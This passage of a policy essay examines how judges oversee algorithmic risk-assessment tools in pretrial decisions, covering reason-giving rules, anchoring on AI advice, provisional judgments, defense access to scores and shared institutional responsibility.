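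Writing reasons takes 10 minutes. Departing from the recommendation also exposes the judge to extra blame if things go wrong, and the judge would work 15 minutes to avoid that. The judge feels weakly about 10 of the disagreements and would spend 10 minutes on each to decide as he or she thinks right. The judge would spend 20 minutes on each of another 10, and 40 minutes on each of the last 10.

The judge departs when

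strength of disagreement > blame + time to explain departing − time to explain agreeing.

Under a departure-only rule, the right-hand side is 15 + 10 − 0 = 25 minutes, so the judge departs only in the 10 cases with the strongest disagreement. The record contains 90 agreements, although the judge thought the tool was wrong in 20 of them. If the judge must spend 10 minutes on reasons either way, the right-hand side falls to 15 + 10 − 10 = 15 minutes, and the judge departs in 20 cases.

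| Rule | Extra cost of departing | Departures | Writing time for 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 15 minutes | 20 | None |
| Reasons for departures only | 25 minutes | 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Full reasons for every decision | 15 minutes | 20 | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| Full reasons for departures, two-minute reasons for agreement | 23 minutes | 10 | 4 hours 40 minutes |
| Full reasons for a random tenth of all decisions | 15 minutes | 20 | About 1 hour 40 minutes |

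Requiring reasons for both choices removes the difference in effort but not the difference in blame, so the judge still follows the recommendation in the 10 cases of weak disagreement. The requirement also works only if giving reasons for agreeing takes about as much effort as giving reasons for departing. If judges can write only "I agree with the assessment", most of the incentive to agree returns.

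Requiring written reasons in a random tenth of cases removes the incentive and takes about as much total writing time as the departure-only rule. The court would have to draw the sample after each decision, so that judges would expect in every case that they might have to explain their decision. But most departures would have no written reasons, which would leave defendants with little to appeal. A court could reduce this problem by always requiring reasons for detention, whatever the tool recommended, as Kentucky's House Bill 327 would have done.

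Some lawmakers may want to make it harder for judges to depart from the tool's recommendations. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, most judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, so a rule that discouraged weakly held disagreements might have prevented some mistakes there. But the disagreements a judge doesn't feel strongly about aren't necessarily the ones where the judge is wrong. The added burden is also just as great when the tool is wrong, as it often seems to have been in Dane County.

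How strongly a requirement to give reasons discourages departures depends on enforcement. Virginia's judges often leave out the reason for a departure, and a judge who can do so without penalty has little reason to avoid departing. Green argues that requirements to give written reasons for overrides still need proper evaluation. That evaluation should count how often judges change their decision to avoid writing, as well as how many fill in the form.

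### Recording the judge's own view first

Green considers it promising to have people decide before they see the advice, which should reduce anchoring.

Much of the evidence on this comes from other professions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far pathologists moved from their own baseline assessments towards an AI's advice, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. A judge who planned a sentence of 12 months, saw a recommendation of 18 and imposed 15 would score 0.5. The pathologists averaged 0.51, and they moved further towards the advice under time pressure.

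Moving halfway toward the AI's estimate isn't necessarily a mistake. If an expert and an AI are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, the average of their estimates will usually be more accurate than either one. This argument is weaker for sentencing, where there may be no correct number to estimate. The study suggests that a baseline makes the influence of advice visible, but experts who have one may still be influenced a good deal. The result on time pressure is especially concerning for hearings that last five minutes.

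*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a common experimental design that courts could copy. Participants make a prediction, see an AI's advice and then make a final decision, rating their confidence from 1 to 7 before and after the advice. Suppose a judge first writes "detain, confidence 3" and then, after the tool also recommends detention, "detain, confidence 7". The tool has made the judge more confident, and a record of decisions alone wouldn't show that. Participants also had to identify the features that the AI had highlighted. A court could likewise ask the judge to name the fact that raised a defendant's score the most, which would be better evidence that the judge consulted the tool than a ticked box.

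The experiment by Tetlock and colleagues strengthens the concern that a judge who has written down a provisional decision may resist good advice. The danger is probably greater if judges have to justify every change of mind to a superior. A court could keep provisional views confidential and use them only for research, but then a defendant couldn't use the judge's provisional view to show that the tool had changed the sentence.

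Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find substantial gaps in research on how judges respond to AI advice and how those responses vary between people and settings. A court that introduces provisional views should therefore do so in randomly chosen cases and compare the results. For AI-drafted orders, the court could, for example, have some judges write a short outline of their reasoning before they see the draft and have others start from the draft.

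### Asking for reasons in neutral words

The wording of a duty to explain may also affect whether people think or become defensive. Patil and colleagues contrast asking people to "justify/defend your views" with asking them to "help us to understand why you see things as you do". They suggest that such small changes can have major effects, although researchers haven't fully investigated them.

A judge given a form headed "Justification for departure" can tell that agreement with the AI recommendation was expected. The question "Which facts about this defendant mattered most to your decision?" works equally well whether the judge followed the recommendation or departed from it, and doesn't reveal what the reader hopes to find. A court could test the two versions at almost no cost.

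### Giving the defense access

A defense lawyer who can see the tool's inputs and output can challenge them before the judge decides, when accountability is most useful. Stewart's review of lawsuits suggests that evidence of how a system behaved also helps people who challenge it after the decision.

One case in Judge Garcia's courtroom suggests that giving defense lawyers access to scores can lead judges to explain their decisions. Esthappan watched Garcia rule on six cases within half an hour, using a standard script. In the seventh, a public defender cited the defendant's low score to argue for release. Garcia interrupted to order detention, but she departed from the script and explained that the weapon outweighed the score. This gave the defendant a specific reason that an appeal court could examine, although Garcia might have explained her decision anyway because the charge was serious.

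Access to their scores does little for defendants who have no lawyer. In three of the four counties Esthappan studied, judges described a "public defender crisis" that frequently left people unrepresented. One judge worried that these defendants weren't getting fair results, but said that a judge can't act as their attorney. If a court gives defendants their scores but no one to interpret them, it has met a disclosure rule without making the decision much easier to contest.

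### Sharing responsibility with those who choose the tool

Green proposes shifting the main burden from the individual overseer to the institution. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have a chance to review that justification before the agency could adopt the tool.

The same principle could apply after adoption, by making each participant answer for what they control:

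- the pretrial service, for the accuracy of the facts it enters;
- the developer, for whether the predictions match what defendants go on to do;
- the legislature or court administration, for the cut-offs that turn predictions into recommendations;
- the judge, for the decision about this defendant.

A defendant in Kentucky might have a score of 13, just below the old cut-off for high risk. If people with that score missed court far more often than the checklist predicted, the developer should explain why. If the prediction was accurate but the legislature recommended release at a level of risk that the public wouldn't accept, that was the legislature's choice. If the file mentioned a recent threat to a witness and the judge never read it, the judge should answer for not reading it.

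Each participant may blame the others. Tetlock told Beck that accountability to many audiences can lead to "analysis paralysis", and a judge who shares responsibility with three institutions may also feel less of it. Assigning each kind of failure to one participant reduces the risk of blame-shifting but doesn't remove it, because failures overlap. If a clerk enters someone else's conviction in a defendant's record and the judge doesn't notice, both have made a mistake. The judge should still have a duty to check, and the clerk's office should still have to correct its records.

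Green's proposal would also assign some decisions to the institutions that should make them. A Dane County commissioner could reject a recommendation in a single case, but only the county could decide whether to keep using a tool that had not measurably improved decisions.
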